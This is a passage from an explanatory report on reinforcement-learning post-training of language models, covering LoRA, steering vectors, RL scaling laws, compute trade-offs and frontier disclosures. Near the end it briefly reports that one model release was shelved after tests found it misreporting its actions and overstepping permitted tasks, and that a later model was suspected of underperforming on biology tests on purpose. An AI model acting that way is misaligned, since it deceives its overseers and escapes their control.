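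Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. In RL on GSM8K and MATH, rank-1 LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. It trained about 3 million parameters, less than 0.04% of the number in the model. The lab got similar results, including on AIME 2024 and 2025, when it trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger and harder set of problems. Both methods also led the model to write longer reasoning, with more checking and backtracking.

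LoRA worked best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so a group that reused its full fine-tuning settings might wrongly conclude that LoRA fails. LoRA also did worse when applied only to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. In SFT, low ranks fell behind once the dataset was large enough.

Thinking Machines Lab estimates that each RL rollout provides roughly one bit of information, as in the theory of outcome rewards, and that each SFT example provides far more. The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, or about 320,000 bits. A network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so 3 million parameters are more than enough to hold that information. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million rollouts, and the lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce that result too, but it did not test this.

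The calculation limits only how much the model can learn about the reward during training. The model's behaviour can still change a lot, because a few bits of information can be enough to select a very different way of working.

A low-rank update also doesn't show that training only elicited existing abilities. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a rank-1 update recovered 73 to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. Distillation is the method that seemed to add new reasoning patterns in the many-attempt comparisons, yet a rank-1 update was enough for most of its gain here. The 32-billion-parameter model may already have had most of the necessary skills, but the rank of the update doesn't show whether it did.

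Mukherjee and colleagues found that full RL updates have nearly the maximum possible rank, which seems to conflict with the LoRA results. But rank counts every independent direction, however small its effect, and rounding each number in a simple update can add many such directions. Different updates can also produce the same score. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. The full update therefore doesn't show the smallest change that would have worked.

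LoRA could make repeat experiments easier to run, because it takes slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning per training pass and far less memory. Hugging Face's guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, gives instructions for reproducing the results with the company's own training library.

### Steering a model through its activations

For each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer can change what the model writes without changing its original weights.

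Some researchers train these vectors with RL. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that models with one trained vector per layer matched fully RL-trained models on standard mathematics benchmarks. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) recovered a large part of the gain in the same way. They found that the vector in the last layer mainly affected the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Some of the gain from RL may therefore come from starting the solution in a useful way.

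In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They gave its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning written by the distilled model and recorded the base model's activations shortly before each change of approach. They subtracted the overall average activations from the average at these points to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write words such as "wait" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not.

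So the base model already represented something related to backtracking, but fine-tuning had taught the distilled model to act on it, which fits neither simple account. Ward and colleagues call their result an existence proof. The experiment covers one distilled model and measures how often certain words appear, not accuracy.

### How much of the gain steering recovers

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, measured how much of a reasoning model's gain steering could reproduce in its base model. The version published at the ICML conference in 2026 covers nine pairs of models. The method has three steps:

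1. An algorithm sorts the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result.
2. For each category, the researchers train a steering vector that moves the base model towards the reasoning model's next token at points where the two disagree. A small network sets the strength.
3. The base model writes a new solution while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where they disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add.

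The weights of the base model stay fixed, but the method does involve training, because the researchers have to train the vectors. The share of the gain recovered is

$$\frac{\text{steered score} - \text{base score}}{\text{reasoning-model score} - \text{base score}}$$

The table gives some of the results on MATH500. The ORZ models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used RL alone. QwQ-32B had SFT followed by RL.

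| Reasoning model | Base model alone | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B (RL) | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B (RL) | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B (RL) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (SFT) | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B (SFT) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B (SFT and RL) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

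Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gain for the RL-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for SFT, but the average in their table is 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

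The choice of vector matters. In tests on two of the RL-trained pairs, random vectors made the base model worse, and choosing a category at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

Steering fell short of its 76% average for larger models on harder problems, recovering only about half the gain on the two sets of MATH problems for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter RL models. The starting scores also look suspiciously low, since the 32-billion-parameter base model solved 69.5% of GSM8K, slightly less than the 7-billion-parameter one. If the larger model often failed because of the prompt or the answer format, steering may have recovered some points without improving its reasoning, as better test settings did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

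The base model also gets a lot of help from the reasoning model. For the RL-trained pairs, steering affects only about 5 to 12% of tokens, which Venhoff and colleagues consider too few to dictate an answer. But the reasoning model chooses those tokens, and they are the points where it would have continued differently. In a 500-token solution with 30 interventions, choosing among 15 vectors each time could convey over 100 bits, while specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10 bits. The vectors probably don't encode answers, but the reasoning model can still guide the base model away from particular mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the base model could reason as well by itself if it learned only a general timing rule.

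The contrast between RL and SFT is also less certain than the averages suggest. All four RL models come from one project and start from Qwen2.5, a family that responds unusually well to RL. The low recovery for distilled models could mean that they learned new skills, or that a few steering vectors can't reproduce such a large change in writing style. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may explain the low recovery.

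### Small changes and new abilities

Small internal changes fit the elicitation view but don't establish it, because a slight change at each step can produce a very different solution by the end. For example, if training raises the chance that a model rechecks its work after any given sentence from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of at least one recheck over 200 sentences rises from 18% to 98%.

A model may also need little new information to gain an ability if it already has the component skills. In the string-function experiments, much of what the model lacked was the short rule of working from the innermost function outwards. A small update might be enough to teach this rule, and the model could then solve problems it had failed in a thousand attempts. But a large change in the weights need not bring any new ability, since it may come from a high learning rate or a new style of writing.

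The steering results may not extend to long agent tasks either. Venhoff and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they say their categories are biased towards it. An agent also has to choose tools, interpret their output and keep track of what it has already done. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports that training a model on reasoning and tool use together makes the two interfere with each other, because their updates pull the shared weights in different directions. Vectors that recover a gain in reasoning might therefore recover much less of a gain on agent tasks.

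Zhu and colleagues also examined agents trained for web research and software engineering. RL had left the strongest patterns in their weight matrices almost unchanged, as it had in mathematics. This shows that RL alters weights similarly across these tasks, but an agent could still have learned something new from such changes.

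## How gains grow with training compute

Small changes to a model's weights can produce a large gain, but finding them takes many rollouts, which use compute. For pre-training, developers plan compute use with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small runs and used to predict the results of larger ones. Researchers have recently fitted similar formulas to RL to estimate how much each increase in training compute adds to the gain.

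### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs. Most used an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had some SFT on reasoning examples. From a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems they held back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the team recorded the share of correct attempts, $R$. As the compute $C$ grew, $R$ followed

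$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

The fitted values for the longest run were $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ GPU-hours. The table uses these values for a model with an illustrative starting point of 30%.

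| GPU-hours | Share of the eventual gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 37.2% |
| 10,909 | 50% | 47.3% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 57.7% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.7% |
| 200,000 | 99% | 64.3% |

Raising the compute from 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours adds about 25 points. Another tenfold increase would add only about 2.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the run and used it to forecast the next 50,000. The measured results stayed close to the forecast. But the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours, which made the test less demanding. In the example, only 1.6 points were left to predict. The other forecasts had a similar advantage. In the standard runs, the team fitted the first 8,000 hours and predicted up to 16,000, and according to the fitted values, those runs had already made 90% of their eventual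 gain by 8,000 hours.

The choice of curve still mattered. When the team fitted a power law, the usual form for pre-training, to the same first half of the long run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%, while the real curve was levelling off near 65%. So a developer can use the S-curve to judge when a run is nearly finished, but it is much less certain that the S-curve can predict the ceiling from the steep early part.

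Evidence from repeat runs is scarce, but these experiments provide some. Khatri and colleagues ran their standard recipe three times, for 16,000 GPU-hours each, and the fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 points. They treat differences of less than 2 points between ceilings as noise.

### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of training problems and one method, and changing the method could move it substantially. For example, the GPUs that generate rollouts and the GPUs that update the weights run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch distorts training because the ratio $\rho$ in the GRPO update depends on those probabilities. Computing the final layer in 32-bit precision on both sets of GPUs raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

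Some recipes failed before reaching a ceiling. A GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that training at their standard batch size usually broke down once 10 to 15% of rollouts were cut off.

The ScaleRL recipe combines the best settings. In this recipe, reversing one choice at a time hardly moved the ceiling. Every variant finished within the 2-point margin, and the choices mainly affected how quickly the model reached it. This suggests that the earlier low ceilings came from faults in weak recipes rather than from a natural limit of each method, and that a good recipe has enough safeguards to survive losing one. A laboratory that copies a recipe but misses a detail such as numerical precision could therefore see its gain stop early and wrongly blame the base model.

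Larger changes did raise ScaleRL's own ceiling:

| Change to ScaleRL | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Standard settings, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 |
| Maximum response length raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 |

Longer responses and larger batches slowed progress at first, so a team that compared only short runs would have rejected them. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance using a sixth as much RL compute. Performance that has levelled off can therefore start improving again, but in these experiments that took a better base model, more tokens per attempt or a different training setup, and running the same job for longer did little.

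All these ceilings apply to problems from the same collection as the training problems. Runs with small batches kept improving on such problems while stalling on outside benchmarks.

### Larger models learn faster

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model instead. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems and running each configuration three times. The peer-reviewed version by Tan and colleagues appeared in July 2026. Their measure is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong, $L$. For a model with $N$ parameters they find

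$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The intercept $E(N)$ sets the overall level of errors for a model with $N$ parameters, and $k(N)$ sets how fast they fall as compute increases. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the errors by $10^{-k}$. As $N$ grows, $k$ rises towards the limit $K_{\max}$, reaching half that limit at $N = N_0$.

One of their fits for the base models gives $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion. Putting these into the formula gives:

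| Model size | Errors removed by 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10% | 2.5 million times |
| 14 billion | 15% | 21,000 times |
| 32 billion | 20% | 1,400 times |
| 72 billion | 23% | 430 times |
| No limit on size | 27% | 170 times |

Model size greatly affects how much RL improves performance, at least up to 32 billion parameters. With little training compute, though, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps with the same compute.

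The evidence that this advantage levels off is weaker. Only one model in the series is larger than 32 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the trend beyond that model. Their estimates of $N_0$ for Qwen2.5 also range from 11.5 to 28.3 billion, depending on the fitting method and on whether they used base or instruction-tuned models.

They repeated the experiment on Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted well, and they call the law independent of architecture, but the rates differed. In matching fits for instruction-tuned models, $K_{\max}$ was 0.128 for Qwen2.5 and 0.089 for Llama 3. At these rates, ten times the compute would remove about 25% of a very large Qwen2.5 model's errors and 19% of a very large Llama 3 model's. The shape of the curve was repeatable across the two families, but one family's rate would not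 have accurately predicted the other's gains.

Taken literally, this formula implies that enough compute would eventually remove every error. The same kind of power law misled Khatri and colleagues when they tried it on their own run. The most likely explanation is that Tan and colleagues measured the steep middle of an S-curve, which looks straight on logarithmic axes. They say the rate is nearly constant during the rapid part of the improvement, and in an appendix they show that an S-shaped formula also fits the data well.

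Tan and colleagues also tested whether a developer can reuse problems. They kept the total amount of training fixed but had the model go through smaller sets of problems repeatedly. Up to 25 passes did no significant harm, while 100 passes led to overfitting. Reuse makes a shortage of training tasks less pressing, though it may make the model less likely to solve a problem when given many attempts. In the extended GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, which made about 29 passes through its problems, single-attempt accuracy kept rising while pass@256 fell. Tan and colleagues measured only single-attempt accuracy, so they would not have seen such a loss.

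The best number of rollouts per problem also depended on the amount of training compute. With 7-billion-parameter models, using few rollouts per problem gave the most improvement per unit of compute at first, but using up to 32 worked better when more compute was available.

### Dividing a compute budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between a larger model and more training. Scaling laws give a recommended split for pre-training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, October 2026) looks for the equivalent in RL, using small game-playing agents rather than language models. The agents trained on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons to explore.

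In the games Craftax and Starpilot, the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.43 or 0.44. With ten times the compute, an agent should therefore be about 2.7 times as large and train on about 3.7 times as much gameplay. The best batch size also grew with compute, while the best learning rate stayed almost constant. Predictions of the best model size for a budget ten times larger than any used in the fit were 3% too high in Craftax and 31% too high in Starpilot, but neither error reduced performance much.

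The team could not reliably extrapolate average game scores, which jumped unevenly as agents learned, so they predicted an Elo rating instead. As in chess, the rating is based on matches; each game level counts as a match that the higher-scoring agent wins. Forecasts of this rating were reasonably accurate at ten times the compute used to fit them. At a hundred times, they were about 80 rating points too high in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in the predicted win rate. Even so, the large Craftax run more than doubled the best published score, from 20.6% to 54.0%, though it used far more training data than the previous record-holder.

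Zheng, Lyle and colleagues also found a range of compute budgets in Craftax where the trend reversed. The larger of two models was ahead at a small budget, fell behind at three times that budget, and led again at ten times. Their explanation is that agents first learn to fight enemies for easy rewards, then learn to enter the dungeon for larger ones and stop fighting. Since the new skill replaces the old one, the agent doesn't need a larger network at this stage, and the smaller model benefits from seeing more of the game.

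They conclude that no single scaling law may hold for every RL environment. The result doesn't transfer directly to language models, which start from pre-training instead of from scratch. But language-model RL increasingly mixes many kinds of task. Learning one rewarded behaviour may crowd out another there too, and a smooth average across tasks could hide this.

### Ord's comparison with inference

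The studies by Khatri's and Tan's teams used far less compute than frontier developers do. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to estimate how much compute RL gains require at the frontier, using the few charts that OpenAI has published. He concluded that improving a model through RL takes much more compute than getting the same improvement by letting it think for longer.

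When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute the finished model uses for each answer. Both cover roughly a hundredfold range. Ord reads a rise from about 33% to 66% on the RL chart and from about 20% to 80% on the inference chart. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. If 100 times more inference compute takes a model from 20% to 80%, the same gain from RL would take about 10,000 times more compute. By the same rule, ten times more RL compute improves accuracy about as much as $\sqrt{10}$ (about three) times more inference compute.

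The figure of 10,000 is rounded up, which hardly affects the argument. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart, which covers the training of both o1 and its successor o3, rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times the compute.

Ord checks the rule against other charts. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and matched its performance with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. But Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He infers that it was probably ten times o3's because that would fit the rule, so this case can't test the rule.

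The argument therefore rests on a few charts from one company, mostly for a single mathematics competition. It assumes that the straight part of each curve is typical and that the difference between o1 and o3 is a longer run of RL. The effects of the two kinds of scaling are also hard to separate because RL tends to lengthen a model's answers, so some of the improvement on the RL chart may come from using more tokens.

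Ord also estimates how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute gives a similar gain, and Ord squares that figure to get a million times more RL compute. This estimate is much more speculative, because one of the studies concerned programs that play board games, and squaring the figure magnifies any error in it.

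The S-curve in Khatri and colleagues' long training run went from 20% to 80% of the eventual gain with about five times the compute, whereas OpenAI's curves kept rising over a ten-thousandfold range of compute. This may be partly because OpenAI changed the training problems, the models and the permitted length of answers as it scaled up, so that its long, shallow line consists of several steep S-curves in a row. If so, Ord's estimate of the compute needed for a given gain includes the compute used to move from each curve to the next, and more compute alone would not have continued the line.

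### Why growth from a low base happens once

Gains from RL have so far required little extra training compute because developers were using so little for RL. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. DeepSeek could therefore have increased RL about 27-fold ($1/0.0375 \approx 27$) before it used as much compute as pre-training. Total training compute would have risen from 1.04 to 2 times the pre-training amount, which is less than double. By Ord's rule, this increase would improve performance about as much as using five times more compute for inference. A second 27-fold increase would add the same gain again, but would multiply total training compute by about 14.

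The table shows what a tenfold increase in RL does to the total training bill from different starting points.

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pre-training | Total training compute multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.33 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 |

Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while no more than doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by nearly a million, which no developer could afford in the foreseeable future.

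Some developers may already have made the gains that take little extra compute. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that xAI used about as much compute on RL as on pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but not quite there. He expected "another jump or two" in reasoning from scaling RL by a further 10 or 100 times, and then no more gains from little extra compute. His seems to be the latest public estimate of the ratio of RL to pre-training compute, and it is an outsider's guess. Frontier models have continued to improve since then, but public results don't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

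Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* also considers what happens as growth in RL compute converges with growth in total training compute. OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3 within months. Total training compute at the frontier grows only about fourfold a year, so once RL takes up a large share of it, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. RL would then keep improving models, but only as fast as the overall compute budget and better methods allow. On OpenAI's AIME curve, each tenfold increase still added about 16 points.

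### Replies to Ord

Readers of Ord's essay objected that scaling RL and scaling inference are not interchangeable. A model with little RL may stop improving long before it has used 100 times more inference compute, and RL raises the level at which it stops. DeepSeek's results support this, since majority voting improved GPT-4o's AIME 2024 score far less than RL improved R1-Zero's.

Ord largely accepts this. He credits RL with teaching models to use much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But he argues that the developer pays for training only once and for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much RL adds when answer length stays the same.

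Estimates of that amount differ even when they use the same data. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed about half of the improvement to training and half to extended thinking. Ord compared the two models at equal length on a set of mock AIME problems and attributed 4 points to RL and 45 to longer answers. One reason for the difference is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Epoch AI counts the benefit of those extra tokens as an effect of training, while Ord attributes it to longer answers. Both comparisons assume that the older model is a fair stand-in for the newer one's base, but Anthropic may have changed other things between them.

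Ord suggests that RL scales poorly because it gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. That can't be the whole explanation, because a constant 10,000-fold difference in efficiency would shift RL's curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. For the curve to be shallower, efficiency has to fall as training goes on.

Responses that get longer during training could have that effect. In R1-Zero's training, response length grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. This alone could halve the slope. If so, developers could partly avoid the poor scaling by keeping responses short, which would allow more updates with the same compute, but they would lose some of the benefit of inference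 scaling.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with more inference, spending on inference often looks more efficient than spending on RL, but it disputes how long the cost burden will last. The cost of reaching any given level of capability has been falling quickly, so a model that is expensive to run today may soon be cheap. One way to lower the cost is distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on solutions that took a lot of inference to find.

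Falling prices help less if developers keep moving to longer tasks. According to the summary of Ord's follow-up essay in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), agents can do longer and longer tasks, but the cost of doing them may be growing even faster. The price of a fixed level of performance can fall while the price of the best performance available rises.

Epoch AI also considers the evidence on RL scaling thin, and thinks developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues make this plausible. Changing numerical precision alone moved a performance ceiling by 9 points, and a larger base model outperformed a smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Ord's charts show what OpenAI's methods achieved in 2024 and early 2025. A better method could shift the whole curve, producing a larger gain for the same spending, without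 making the curve steeper. Each new method would then bring a one-off improvement, but the next tenfold increase would still cost as much as Ord calculates.

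## What frontier developers report and what outsiders can check

The companies that do the largest RL runs publish little about them. DeepSeek and the Olmo team released scores or weights from separate stages of training, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish only final benchmark results for their flagship models. Outsiders have to use compute estimates, suppliers' remarks and comparisons between versions to judge what post-training contributed to those models.

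### Progress without a bigger pre-training run

In late 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by expert mathematicians, and the best model at the time solved about 2% of them. A little over a month later, according to the essay *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved 25%. OpenAI reported this score itself. Reasoning models write much longer answers than earlier models, so some of the gain probably came from inference scaling.

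Larger-scale pre-training had meanwhile disappointed OpenAI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5, its very large model of early 2025, worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Earlier GPT generations had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations for pre-training, but Epoch AI estimates that it used fewer than GPT-4.5 did.

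Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop mainly to OpenAI's decision to focus on scaling post-training. This is plausible because RL compute was still growing from a low base. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively.

The estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's research and development spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes most of OpenAI's 2024 compute to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving users. So GPT-5 is evidence that a developer can improve a model without a bigger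 pre-training run, but weaker evidence that it can do so cheaply. OpenAI may also have improved its pre-training data or methods between the two models, in which case GPT-5's base model could be as strong as GPT-4.5's despite using less compute.

Scale AI, which sells training data and RL environments to developers including Google DeepMind and Meta, also reports a shift toward RL. In February 2026, Chetan Rane, its product head for RL environments, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved RL. He said the share had probably been below a quarter six months earlier.

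This is one supplier's rough estimate of its own order book, and Rane had a commercial interest in describing RL as a growing business. It does not show RL's share of any developer's compute or how much the customers' models improved. It may be more useful to know that, to train a model to use banking websites, Scale AI's staff have to build environments that cover almost every step a user might take. If each new kind of task needs this much preparation, developers can repeat the gain, but they have to pay for much of the work again.

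### Looking for a fixed base

The best evidence from a closed developer would be a series of releases, all post-trained from the same base model, with scores for each. DeepSeek came close with V3 and R1, since it named their common base. OpenAI does not seem to have identified the base models of its recent releases as clearly.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2 as the latest model family in the GPT-5 series. But a company can replace the base model without renaming the product line, so the name doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 share a base model.

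The closest thing to such a statement concerns GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training after a security incident that summer. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI kept some larger RL runs "for future versions of Astra" paused longer than the rest, and restarted a large one on August 28. OpenAI was therefore planning to improve Astra with more RL while preparing its first release, much as the Olmo team extended the RL run behind Olmo 3 to get Olmo 3.1. This makes a shared base plausible but doesn't establish one, because a run meant for a future version could start from newly pre-trained weights.

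OpenAI had intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the first planned successor, in October, but shelved it over safety concerns. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The new model sometimes misreported its actions and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involved a trade-off.

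Outsiders can't test GPT-6.1 Astra, so they can infer little from the decision about whether it was more capable. The decision does show that the releases they can test are a selected sample. A version that scores well but behaves badly stays inside the company, and presumably one that fails to improve does too. Raoof and colleagues published all eight of their RL runs, including six that gained practically nothing, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts it made for each Astra release.

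GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. The table combines claims from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

| Test | Who reports it | Change from GPT-6 Astra | Cost or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (multistep professional work) | OpenAI | +5.2 points | under a third of the cost |
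| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific work by typed commands) | OpenAI | +9 points | under a third of the cost |
| GDPval v2 (long professional projects, OpenAI's internal test) | OpenAI | +6.2 points | 22% fewer output tokens |
| Intelligence Index v5.0.1 (many tests combined) | Artificial Analysis | from about 57 to 62 | $4.00 per task, down from $6.24 |

On GDPval v2 the score rose while the output got shorter, so longer answers can't explain that improvement. Part of the savings came from OpenAI cutting its prices by 20% for input and output tokens and by 60% for cached input, which agents reuse heavily. On the independent index the cost per task fell by 36%, much less than in the two comparisons OpenAI highlighted.

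OpenAI says it trained the new model to produce better slides, spreadsheets and documents and to follow the conventions of fields such as law and finance. This sounds like post-training for particular kinds of work, and several of the reported gains are on such work. Results elsewhere were mixed. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), notes that scores on one group of biology tests fell slightly and that the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Zvi suspects that the model was holding back on the biology tests, which would make the scores a poor measure of its ability.

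Two months is a short time for both a new pre-training run and post-training, which is another reason to suspect the two models share a base. But OpenAI could have started pre-training the later model long before it released GPT-6 Astra.

### Fourteen points a year

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so comparing many releases on it avoids relying on any one company's choice of tests. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on OpenAI's November 2026 research report, Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rate has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

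Ramez Naam, a technology writer, cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. By this rule, a gain of 14 points a year would multiply the horizon by about 7 each year, and a gain of 16.4 points would multiply it by almost 10. The difference is weak evidence of acceleration because the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, and because, as Zvi points out, OpenAI's series contains few models.

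Gains at the frontier have continued across releases for about two years. The index can't show how much of this came from post-training, because developers changed nearly everything else as well. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, for example, reports OpenAI's statement that the model combined several years of research on pre-training, RL and alignment. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that it was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas data centre. That fits Epoch AI's prediction of a return to larger runs, although total compute also depends on how long the run lasted.

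Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which clears the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. The 37-point difference involved no training. One benchmark would move a combined index much less, but most frontier releases now come with new tools and new ways of managing long tasks.

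Even full disclosure might not yield a single percentage for post-training. Suppose a developer has an old and a new base model and an old and a new post-training recipe, and the four combinations score as follows:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Old base model** | 40 | 50 |
| **New base model** | 50 | 75 |

Outsiders see only the releases, which score 40 and 75. The new recipe adds 10 points to the old base model and 25 to the new one, so it accounts for 29% of the 35-point rise if you count the recipe change first and 71% if you count the base model change first. The numbers are invented, but the interaction is realistic, since larger models also gained more from RL in the scaling studies by Tan's and Khatri's teams. For outsiders to measure the effect of post-training on its own, a developer would have to publish at least one of the two unreleased combinations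 of base model and recipe. Frontier laboratories very likely run such comparisons at small scale when they choose a recipe, but they rarely share them.

### Asking agents to do the post-training

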